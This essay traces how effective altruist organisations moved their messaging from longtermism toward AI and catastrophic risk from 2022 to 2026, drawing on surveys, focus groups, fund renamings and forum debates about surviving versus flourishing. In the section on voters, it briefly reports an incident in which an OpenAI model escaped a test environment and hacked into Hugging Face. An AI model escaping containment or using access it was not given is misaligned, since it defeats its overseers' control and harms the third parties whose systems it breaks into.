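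Vanessa, a researcher in technical AI safety, objected to the phrase "PR concerns" because she thought it implied that everyone doing the work was a longtermist and that the talk of catastrophe was for outsiders. She wasn't a longtermist or even sure she was an effective altruist. In her reply to Zabel's memo, she had explained that she cared far more about herself and the people around her than about strangers, and that AI might kill all of them. She thought a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would be about as bad as extinction. She was willing to hire talented people who simply found the mathematics interesting.

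Barnes asked her whether an impartial donor who gave longtermism almost no credence would do more good by funding AI safety than by funding global health or animal welfare. She said yes. Another commenter said that his organisation's rough calculations had also found work on catastrophic risks hard to beat, even counting only the next ten years, though it hadn't compared this work with animal welfare. Lifland's table had shown how much such answers depend on guesses about what the money achieves.

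Townsend agreed with Barnes that the movement was turning away from longtermism, which disappointed him because he found the view compelling. But he denied that Giving What We Can had acted for the sake of its image. It wanted a category that donors could choose for different reasons, whether to protect future generations or because they thought a catastrophe in the next few decades was likely enough that preventing it was the best way to help people now alive. The category could still include projects that make sense only to a longtermist. He said Zabel's memo was one influence on the decision.

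Zabel replied that it "isn't mostly a PR thing" for her, and pointed to her 2022 draft as evidence. She had seen then that people whose real concern was AI were describing it badly because they used terms they had inherited. She favoured the new term more strongly as she came to expect powerful AI sooner. Her draft is good evidence of her own motives, but weaker evidence of why others followed a year later, when the movement's reputation was much worse.

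If the organisations changed their language to improve their image, they did so on little evidence. David Moss, who had tested messages at Rethink Priorities, knew of no study that had directly measured whether the new language would be received better.

Whether the change was deceptive depends on what recruiters then say. Lifland had accepted pitches that began with the danger, as long as they made clear that the long-term future was part of the reason. Giving What We Can's explanation meets that condition by stating both motives. One of Zabel's readers had proposed a similar standard. He thought it could be dishonest to work out how to persuade people with reasons you don't find compelling, but fine to offer those reasons openly to people who see things differently.

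In response to Barnes's accusation, a commenter called Arepo thought the earlier slogans about existential risk had been more dishonest than the new names. People using those slogans warned listeners that everyone they loved might die, but took seriously only disasters that would kill nearly everyone. A listener frightened of dying has just as much reason to fear a nuclear war that kills 90% of people. "Global catastrophic risk" describes that fear more accurately, provided organisations using the name also fund work on such disasters. Open Philanthropy's portfolio listed programmes for AI, pandemics, forecasting and recruiting, but none for nuclear war.

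### From catastrophic risk to AI

Zabel had predicted that if powerful AI began to seem close, an introduction through effective altruism would look increasingly out of touch. On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One reason, according to Bowerman (2025) in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, was that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030.

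80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and in 2025 it kept that ranking but changed how it used its staff. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it said it would do less to build the effective altruism community and would produce almost nothing new on unrelated causes, though its old articles would stay online and its job board would still list some other work. This mattered to the whole movement because many people had first encountered effective altruism through its career advice. 80,000 Hours admitted that other causes would become more neglected as a result, and hoped that new groups would take them up.

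80,000 Hours denied that its values had changed. It still aimed to do "the most good for others over the long term", and counted concern for future generations among the ideas that could help with AI. It also thought people in some jobs badly needed these values, for instance at an AI company, where a well-meaning employee can do a lot of accidental harm. Zabel had listed a similar argument against her own proposal, noting that some of her colleagues particularly wanted altruistic people around powerful technology. 80,000 Hours therefore took only part of her advice, making AI its subject while continuing to teach the ethics.

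An appeal based on a date may need revising. After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. The new wording hardly weakens its case, since ten years is still little time to train people. But the change illustrates MacAskill's reason for preferring to promote goals, which can stay the same when a forecast changes.

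The turn to AI also affected what people called themselves. By 2025 forum users were arguing about colleagues who described themselves as "EA adjacent". One declared that he was still an effective altruist and that the fraud at FTX had no bearing on whether the philosophy was right. Another had joined when the main subject was global poverty, and no longer felt close to a movement that seemed to talk mostly about AGI.

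Open Philanthropy changed its language twice more. It renamed its "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" programme "Navigating Transformative AI". *Updating the name of Open Philanthropy's AI program* says the new name better represents the work Open Philanthropy intends to fund, which includes helping humanity reach the best outcomes as well as avoiding the worst. The post adds that it is better to say what one is for than what one is against. The new name mentions neither the future nor risk, but the change moves the programme a little closer to MacAskill's concern with how well the future goes.

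On 18 November 2025, the whole of Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives reasons unrelated to the dispute over longtermism: the organisation now worked with many donors besides Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, outsiders confused it with better-known bodies, and it no longer published enough of its internal reasoning for "Open" to fit. Gertler (2025), in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, also presented the change as a way to help more funders. Berger had wanted more distance from the effective altruism brand the year before, but the published explanation doesn't mention that aim.

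In 2026 the remaining public funds from the longtermist period began to close. Longview Philanthropy announced the end of its Emerging Challenges Fund, formerly the Longtermism Fund, which had granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors in four years. Longview had decided that it was best at advising major donors, and that running a public fund well took too much time.

EA Funds, which manages several of the movement's grantmaking funds, closed its Long-Term Future Fund and started a Transformative AI Fund with a new team and a somewhat different scope. Alexander had complained about the names of two funds in April 2022, and now both were gone. Giving What We Can had relied on Longview's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund to spend the donations it collected for reducing catastrophic risks. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the organisation approached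 eight possible replacements for evaluation in 2026, and that only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready.

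## 2022 to 2026: what surveys and experiments show about which message persuades

Most of these organisations changed their language before anyone had properly tested how people would respond to it. MacAskill did have some data when he replied to Alexander in the comments under *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. Rethink Priorities had tried out messages on the educated general public, and he took the results to show that longtermism and existential risk did about equally well. The three most successful messages made these points:

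1. COVID-19 showed that people must prepare for pandemics and for other risks to "humanity's long-term future".
2. Any one threat may be unlikely in a given year, but the odds that your children or grandchildren will face one are "uncomfortably high".
3. It is important to ensure a good future for our children's children, and for their children too.

A reader replied that the first two are much more about risk than about longtermism, and suspected that the third did well partly because "ensure a good future" also hints at danger. That would mean messages about risk did best. But none of the three clearly represents either side's approach. The first mentions the long-term future, and the second is about descendants whom many listeners will live to meet. None includes the warning Alexander recommended, that listeners might be killed themselves.

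Rethink Priorities had also compared terms and found that "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk", a problem for anyone who wanted to replace "longtermism" with "existential risk". The tests included no message about AI. When Rethink Priorities asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers, AI came last, though MacAskill didn't think this showed much.

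In November 2023, David Moss told Barnes that he knew of no direct test of the new language. He said the work MacAskill had cited was not designed to test it, and that such tests often produced surprising results. Rethink Priorities was looking for money to run a better test. In its proposal on the funding site Manifund, *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, it wrote that the debate had rested largely on speculation. Donors on the site paid for the work, and Open Philanthropy added more money.

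### Which words people like

Rethink Priorities' *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, published on 7 November 2024, describes three pilot surveys that each asked people how much they liked something on a seven-point scale.

In the first study, about 1,400 American adults rated causes described in either a moderate or a more controversial way. The moderate description of AI work mentioned making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", while the controversial one mentioned threats that could lead to human extinction. People generally liked the controversial versions less, but the gap varied a lot between causes. It almost disappeared for pandemics, even though the controversial version mentioned "the destruction of humanity". The researchers wondered whether COVID-19 had made such warnings sound less alarmist. Each pair of descriptions differed in several ways, so the survey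 cannot isolate the effect of mentioning extinction.

The second survey split about 2,100 American adults into three groups, who saw only names (such as "longtermism"), only descriptions, or both. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" and "existential risk reduction" had the same description, a field that tries to reduce threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous technology. The description of longtermism described influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" as a key moral priority.

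Longtermism did badly in all three groups. Adding a description made people more positive about most of the other unfamiliar names, but not about longtermism. Respondents picked longtermism as their least favourite item more often than any other. The name "global catastrophic risk reduction" did well, just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". "Existential security" did poorly.

The third survey gave about 1,200 British adults both names and descriptions of the ideas. The last column of the table is the researchers' estimate of how often a person would rate AI safety above the other idea.

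| Idea | Average rating out of 7 | Chance that a person rates AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | about 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | about 78% |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average respondent mildly liked longtermism but liked everything else more. Longtermism also came last when the researchers asked which topic people would most like to learn about. Global catastrophic risk came first, with AI safety close behind.

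This is the best direct evidence in favour of the new names, but it is weaker evidence about the arguments behind them. The description of longtermism was abstract and stressed distant dates, while the descriptions of catastrophic risk listed concrete dangers. Moss also thought people might dislike longtermism because it sounds like an ideology. Stephen Clare, who had replied to Barnes, suggested the phrase "caring for future generations", which he found warmer, but the surveys didn't include it. The researchers warned that some longtermist message might still do better than one about catastrophe.

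Liking an idea also doesn't mean someone will join a movement. Each person rated several ideas side by side, which encourages comparison, whereas a student at a university fair usually encounters only one. The researchers hoped to later show people realistic advertisements and count how many were interested in signing up to a mailing list.

They also tested whether people could predict the results by letting them bet on six of the findings at the prediction site Manifold. The bettors correctly expected Americans to prefer "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism", but they got four of the six wrong. For example, they expected effective giving to beat AI safety. These errors support MacAskill's warning that it is easy to guess wrong about messages, although the results went against the word he preferred.

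### What people think extinction would cost

Psychologists had tested something closer to the moral question before the dispute began. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted Parfit's three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They counted anyone who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

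They also tested four variations. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third added a short reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after losing 80% of its people. The last described this future as better than today "in every conceivable way". The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

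| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – |
| Promise of a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without prompting, most people judged extinction by the number of deaths, much as someone focused on the present would. A warning that AI might kill everyone alive therefore appeals to something they already care about. But a few sentences about the future doubled the share who saw extinction as a different kind of loss, so people can quickly adopt the longtermist's reason when they hear it. The largest shift came from telling people the future would be near-perfect, which campaigners cannot honestly promise.

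These judgements of how bad an outcome would be don't show what anyone would do to prevent it, and later work by some of the same researchers suggests that judgement and action may be only loosely connected. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies run between 2022 and 2024 with online participants in the United States and China.

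The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. About three-quarters in each country said 1% or more. Nanda had wanted to persuade newcomers of a 1% risk from AI alone, which is a more specific claim, but most people already seem to accept that the total risk is at least that high. They don't conclude that preventing extinction should come first. The median American said the chance would have to be 30% for it to become society's very highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

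How highly people prioritized extinction also depended on whether they had to rank it against other issues. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. However, people disagreed more about extinction than about any other issue, and a recruiter needs only the minority who would rank it near the top.

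Coleman and colleagues then tried two ways of changing these priorities:

- They asked half of 1,000 Americans to consider first a risk that would kill a city of one million people. This lowered the median chance at which extinction would become the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants weighed extinction against five other issues on a scale from −3 to +3, the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it. The difference was not statistically significant and amounted to 0.07 standard deviations, which is close to nothing.
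- They gave some of another 568 Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the method behind most of the calculations in this dispute. The training left priorities unchanged and cut the median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5%.

The second result should discourage anyone who hopes to persuade people with arithmetic. The participants mostly understood the method, since 85% got at least two of three practice problems right, but they didn't move extinction up their list of priorities. The researchers suspect that such priorities are fairly fixed, though they admit that they did not closely examine how much more people care about those already alive. They also did not compare extinction in general with a specific cause such as AI.

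### Arguments put to newcomers

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey of about 570 Americans. The researchers asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or severe loss of power, showed each person one argument, and asked again. Before the argument, the average answer was 24% and the median was 11%.

In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate afterwards, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3%. Some people read a control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates most, ahead of those about a new and hostile kind of agent.

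An appeal to expert opinion did worst. The text told people that experts put substantial weight on extinction, "e.g. 5%", and one reader plausibly suggested that this may have lowered people's estimates because many had just given a higher figure. In an early round, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. People persuaded by a lecture that presents only one side may therefore change their minds when they hear the counterarguments.

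Noah Wilson's pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, had a much more encouraging result. Each participant spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts on the dangers of AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and about as many said they were more supportive of regulation. But they were reporting their own change of mind just after reading a text meant to produce it, and the pilot had no control group.

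A story about gradually losing control of AI did best and an explanation of how AI systems can take goals too literally did worst, but the differences between the four texts were not statistically significant. Wilson reported effect sizes (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228 for concern and 0.176 for regulation. These measure how much the four groups differed from each other, so they can't show whether reading any of the texts changed people's views, although Wilson interpreted them that way. None of the texts was about future generations.

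People who go to a public lecture are more like the newcomers Nanda had in mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title directly warns living people. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. No self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

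That is a large change for one evening, and it suggests that arguments about near-term danger can persuade interested newcomers. But the attendees had chosen to come, and 93% of them already thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The event had no comparison talk about the long-term future, so nobody knows whether one would have changed their views as much.

### What might move voters

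Campaigners for AI laws need to persuade far more people than recruiters do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that might get the public to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, they showed the messages to 1,063 Americans, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set.

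Messages about jobs came first and messages about children second. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, the age group many of the movement's recruits come from.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast AI could improve, and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. Avoiding reminders of death seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death and did better.

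This method ranks the themes, so one has to finish last even if all six would persuade people. It also records what people say would move them. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. None of the six themes was about future generations, but the same researchers' surveys in five countries had identified a group they call "World Guardians", who are unusually worried that AI will make life harder for future generations. Members of this group often vote and sign petitions, so some politically active people may respond to arguments about future generations.

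The findings are a problem for both Alexander and MacAskill, who wanted to talk about enormous stakes, because most respondents preferred messages about a danger they could picture in their own home or workplace. Gallup (2026) likewise found that job loss remained one of Americans' main worries about AI, and a growing one.

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested a script that began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and then moved on to catastrophe. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions on a dial as they listened. In the first round, the script supported the warning by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives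 did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed to them like scaremongering. Engagious calls the effect sizeable but gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not explain the whole effect.

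The first round also found that people supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These policies included testing AI systems and requiring a way to switch them off. A campaigner who wants only those policies may not need to persuade anyone that extinction is likely, though one who wants a long pause probably has more persuading to do.

According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current problems. This supports Alexander's hope that warning of a near danger would not sound callous. The finding does not show whether governments and funders, whose budgets are limited, neglect one concern when they take up the other.

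### Money and careers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes earlier findings that a message's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour, so its experiment measured donations. People received a £1 bonus after a conversation and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser. A similar experiment could compare a longtermist appeal with a warning about the next ten years.

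The closest thing to a real-money test of appeals to future generations comes from research on climate change. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), some parents read a letter written as if by their own child in the future, others read a letter from an unnamed future person, and a third group read a factual report. Among 1,654 participants, neither letter produced a statistically significant increase over the report in support for climate policies or in willingness to give a bonus to a reforestation charity, and making the letter personal didn't help.

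This result is weak evidence against the idea that donors will give more if someone helps them imagine future people. But climate change is familiar and parents may already have thought about their children's future, so the letters perhaps added little. The researchers did not compare the letters with a message about danger to the parents themselves.

Career changes are even harder to study, because they take years and few people make them. Participants in the tests of AI messages reported their beliefs, their concern or what they thought they might do, but nobody tracked whether they later changed jobs. Despite their faults, the stories that Zabel and others told about how people had entered the field remain the main evidence on career changes.

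### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In a message very like Alexander's, he wrote that the people building advanced AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*. The post reached more people than any experiment could. Forlini (2026) reports that it had more than 150 million views within two days. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction.

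Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences, so this is not proof that emphasizing near danger persuades people. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and reached about 1 million in two days.

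Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right. By September most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, so many were already angry with the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's account, and senators from both parties responded within about two days. A popular claim can also become more popular because people find a claim more plausible when they keep seeing it, whether or not it is true.

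The wording may have mattered too. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical, but the line he quotes, which complains that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", is much milder than saying everyone might be dead by 2030. Because the wording, speaker, allies and public mood all differed, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the response. View counts also include people who thought the post was nonsense.

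About two-thirds of Americans polled that month saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a poll from the same month, found that 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival, though people worried much more about others using AI to do harm. These polls asked different questions from earlier ones, so they can't show how much of the concern was new.

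YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had lived through the same three years of warnings. A campaigner who looked only at the national average would miss this difference between them.

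Support for regulation was high before Coxon's post. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, nearly three-quarters of American adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. After the post, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

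Forlini, who reports on AI for Fortune, complained that Coxon hadn't said what people should do. She thought posts like his left the public anxious and unsure how to respond.

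## 2022 to 2026: priorities that depend on the far future

Someone who gives up longtermism can often keep the same job, because AI safety research and pandemic defences also protect people alive now. Other projects would lose most of their support without longtermism. When organisations dropped the word "longtermism" in 2023, Barnes worried about work to improve the future rather than just ensure that humanity has one, and about plans to save money for later generations.

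### Refuges, food and recovery

The gap is widest for refuges, where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and then rebuild. In a made-up example, a $1 billion shelter holds 1,000 people and has a 50% chance of working, and there is a 1% chance this century of a disaster that kills everyone outside. The shelter saves five lives in expectation, at $200 million each. If the survivors could eventually have 100 trillion descendants, it saves 500 billion lives in expectation, at a fifth of a cent each.

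Unlike the shelter, plans to feed people after a disaster have a good case even when only people alive today count. Suppose smoke from a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests, and $1 billion spent now on food stores and cold-tolerant crops would keep another 500 million people alive. If the chance of such a war is also 1%, the plan saves 5 million expected lives at $200 each, much less than it costs to save a life with malaria nets. The cost per life saved is a millionth of the shelter's because the plan could save a million times as many people alive today.

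The case for helping survivors rebuild depends partly on the far future. Instructions for making fertiliser could save people from hunger in the first year, but an archive for readers three centuries later would help no one alive today. David Goodman's essay on preserving information shared second place in a 2025 contest, according to *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition Winners*.

How much a longtermist should spend on such work depends on how well survivors would recover without it. In the replies to Barnes, the forum user titotal asked why humanity wouldn't recover from a virus that spared only remote places, since people wouldn't forget how to read. Another user, Pablo, answered that a population of a few thousand would stay vulnerable for a long time, and that the relevant risk is the total it faces until its numbers recover. Arepo thought effective altruists were far too confident that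 a civilisation which had collapsed once would go on to settle space. If Arepo is right, a disaster that leaves many survivors could still destroy most of the future a longtermist hopes for, and preventing it would be a high priority on both views.

### Lasting safety and patient money

Present-focused donors also have little reason to care whether safety lasts. They should pay about the same for a treaty that halves the risk of extinction for the next hundred years as for one that halves it for the next thousand. Nearly everyone now alive will be dead before the difference matters, unless medicine greatly lengthens their lives. A longtermist might pay several times as much for the longer treaty.

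Some longtermists would invest money now for later generations to spend, an approach 80,000 Hours calls "patient longtermism". At 5% a year after inflation, $1 million grows to about $17 billion in 200 years. The money would help nobody alive today, and the donor has to trust the trustees and governments that control it over those two centuries. If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, there is a 36% chance that humanity will be extinct before the 200 years are up. A longtermist who expects AI to determine humanity's prospects within a few decades has good reason to spend the money sooner.

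The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that most attempts to shape the distant future would have much lasting effect. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) cites research on American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, which found that half a century later the worst-hit areas did not differ significantly from the least affected in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some effects may last longer, such as lower social trust in the parts of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade, but researchers have found only a few dozen such effects, and many of those are disputed.

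Lasting effects can also be hard to judge. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, and Thorstad thinks it is still very hard to say whether the change was good or bad. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve a society's values gradually, one of the few distinctively longtermist projects Alexander could think of.

His other example was faster economic growth. A chapter summary in *Summary thread* argues that speeding up progress is rarely as valuable as reducing existential risk. The benefit of surviving grows with the length of humanity's history, while the benefit of reaching every stage of that history a year earlier generally stays the same however long it lasts.

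### Suffering, locked-in values and digital minds

Some people doubt that a long future would be good. In March 2025 the EA Forum held a debate on whether to prevent extinction or improve the future. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), Charlie Harrison warned that the future could be very bad if people treat digital minds, meaning conscious software, as they now treat livestock. Longtermists call the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale an "s-risk". A donor focused on the present has almost no reason to fund work on it, because hardly any of the possible victims exist yet.

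Someone with a person-affecting view may still have a very strong reason to prioritize the far future. Michael St Jules, another contributor, rejected the usual longtermist reason for preventing extinction because he saw no value in making sure that future beings exist for their own sake. On his view, extinction mainly harms the billions of people who would die in it. But if humanity survives, astronomical numbers of beings will have lives that go well or badly, so he would put improving those lives first.

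People also disagree about how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Aaron Bergman won the 2025 essay contest by arguing that no amount of happiness can make up for some suffering. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that suffering deserves about four to ten times the weight of happiness. He nonetheless suspects, though he is far from certain, that making good futures better is usually the higher priority. He expects people to miss chances to create happiness more often than they create suffering, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce.

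A future could also go wrong without much suffering. MacAskill, who had warned about locked-in values in his comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, thought a large share of the future's expected value is lost this way. Dictatorships usually end when the dictator dies or somebody overthrows him. But software doesn't age, and a ruler whose army and police were machines would have less to fear from a revolt.

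A dictatorship that took power in 2040 would oppress billions of people who are alive today, so the present-focused case for preventing it is strong. The case is even stronger for anyone who expects AI to let living people survive for a thousand years. But some permanent arrangements, such as today's governments dividing up space forever, might suit everyone now alive and harm only later generations. One of MacAskill's essays considers making such commitments explicitly temporary.

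Digital minds raise a similar problem. If some existing AI systems have experiences, a view that counts every being now alive should count them too, but it would leave out the far larger number people might create later, whose treatment may depend on laws and habits that form in the next few decades. The forum user zdgroff thought research on digital minds, and on how political institutions should deal with them, might be promising enough to compete with work on extinction. In a comment under Tremlett's *Announcing* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that being nice to today's language models would improve the far future, and had not seen anyone write up the argument that it would.

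### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill's essays compare two ways to improve the long-term future, which are to increase "Surviving" or to increase "Flourishing". Surviving is the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century. Flourishing is how good the future will be if it does, as a share of the best future people could realistically hope for. MacAskill and Trammell (2025) multiply the two in *The basic case for better futures* to estimate the value of the future. MacAskill thinks the chance of surviving is above 80% and the value of a surviving future is below 10% of that best future. The table starts from those two figures and raises each by ten percentage points.

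| Situation | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Survival becomes more likely | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| A surviving future becomes better | 80% | 20% | 16% |

The better future adds eight points and the better chance of survival adds one. On these figures, removing all risk of catastrophe would add two points, the same as raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 points, or 36 times as much as removing all the risk. If the chance of survival is 99% and the value of a surviving future is only 1%, that ratio rises to almost 10,000.

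Someone who counts only people alive now would rank the two improvements the other way round. Raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points would save 800 million of today's eight billion people in expectation, while doubling the value of the far future may not help any of them.

The result also depends on the estimate of 10%, which seems very low for a world that has avoided catastrophe. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare the best futures to a small island that a ship could easily miss. People asked to imagine utopia tend to describe a society like their own, with plenty of everything and without its worst faults. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a society could still fall far short of what is possible, because people may be making moral mistakes they haven't noticed. A reader who thinks a surviving world would probably reach 90% of its potential should prefer to work on survival.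 Ten more points of survival would then add nine points of value, compared with eight for ten more points of flourishing.

MacAskill gives two further arguments for working on flourishing. The first is that this work is more neglected, because nearly everyone has selfish reasons to prevent a catastrophe but few people think about making a good future much better. The second, which he takes from Trammell, is that a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worth less than average.

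But adding ten points to flourishing may be harder than adding ten points to survival, and if it is more than eight times as hard, the advantage in the table disappears. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that flourishing and survival are priorities of roughly the same size. He suggests starting with ways to stop a few people from gaining too much power, to give AI good values that it can reflect on, and to make better decisions about space and digital minds.

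MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can find its own way to a very good future. In that state, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions carefully while keeping many options open. He opposes committing to a particular utopia now because people today have almost no idea what the best futures would look like.

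### The forum's debate in March 2025

MacAskill had taken part in the EA Forum's debate five months before he published the essays. From 17 to 23 March 2025, users placed themselves on a scale to show whether they thought an extra person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving futures in which humanity survives. Toby Tremlett, who announced the debate, thought Alexander's advice to talk about existential risk made sense. But he wrote that if the movement stopped discussing longtermism, it would also stop discussing projects that common sense and the fear of extinction give no reason to pursue.

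Many people who favoured work on extinction doubted that anyone knew how to improve the far future. A user called Buck thought improving the future was probably more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable. Another, Mjreard, thought extinction was one of the very few events, perhaps the only one, whose effects would last through much of the future. Tremlett was uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure it exists, because visions he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him today.

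On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that most people have reason to worry about extinction, but few are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Someone replied that environmentalists, libertarians and almost every other political movement try to steer humanity somewhere better. Shiller answered that most of them assume the world will keep working much as it has for 50 years, and that far fewer people are planning for a time when AI as capable as humans is common.

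Some voters thought the future might be worse than no future at all. John Salter expected it to be bad on average, so he thought preventing extinction would only create more of that bad future. When another user asked why he didn't favour extinction, he replied that it would be hard to bring about without breaking good rules such as not killing people. David Mathers wrote that he had no idea how to answer the debate's question, and Anthony DiGiovanni called that the most honest answer.

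The votes are hard to interpret because the debate defined extinction as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. If AI systems killed every human and then lived good lives themselves, that counted as survival, though for people alive now it would be as bad as any other human extinction. William Kiely ignored the definition and voted fairly strongly for preventing extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt voted for improving the future because he thought AI mostly threatens the value of futures in which some kind of intelligent life survives. He wanted risks from AI to get the most attention, so his vote for "better futures" was largely a vote for work that others would call preventing extinction.

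Ryan Greenblatt guessed that if AI took over, there would be only about a one in three chance of it killing nearly all humans within a century. Another contributor put the chance of extinction this century, as the debate defined it, at much less than 1%. If that is right, preventing extinction would gain very little, and MacAskill's comparison favours flourishing even more. But a funder who wanted to stop AI from seizing power would learn little from the total vote, because supporters of that work could reasonably choose either side.

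### If every century is dangerous

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) asked how valuable it is to prevent extinction this century if every later century is just as dangerous. The paper extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Thorstad developed the argument further in *High risk, low reward*.

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of getting through this century, (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> of getting through the next one too, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is

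*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + …

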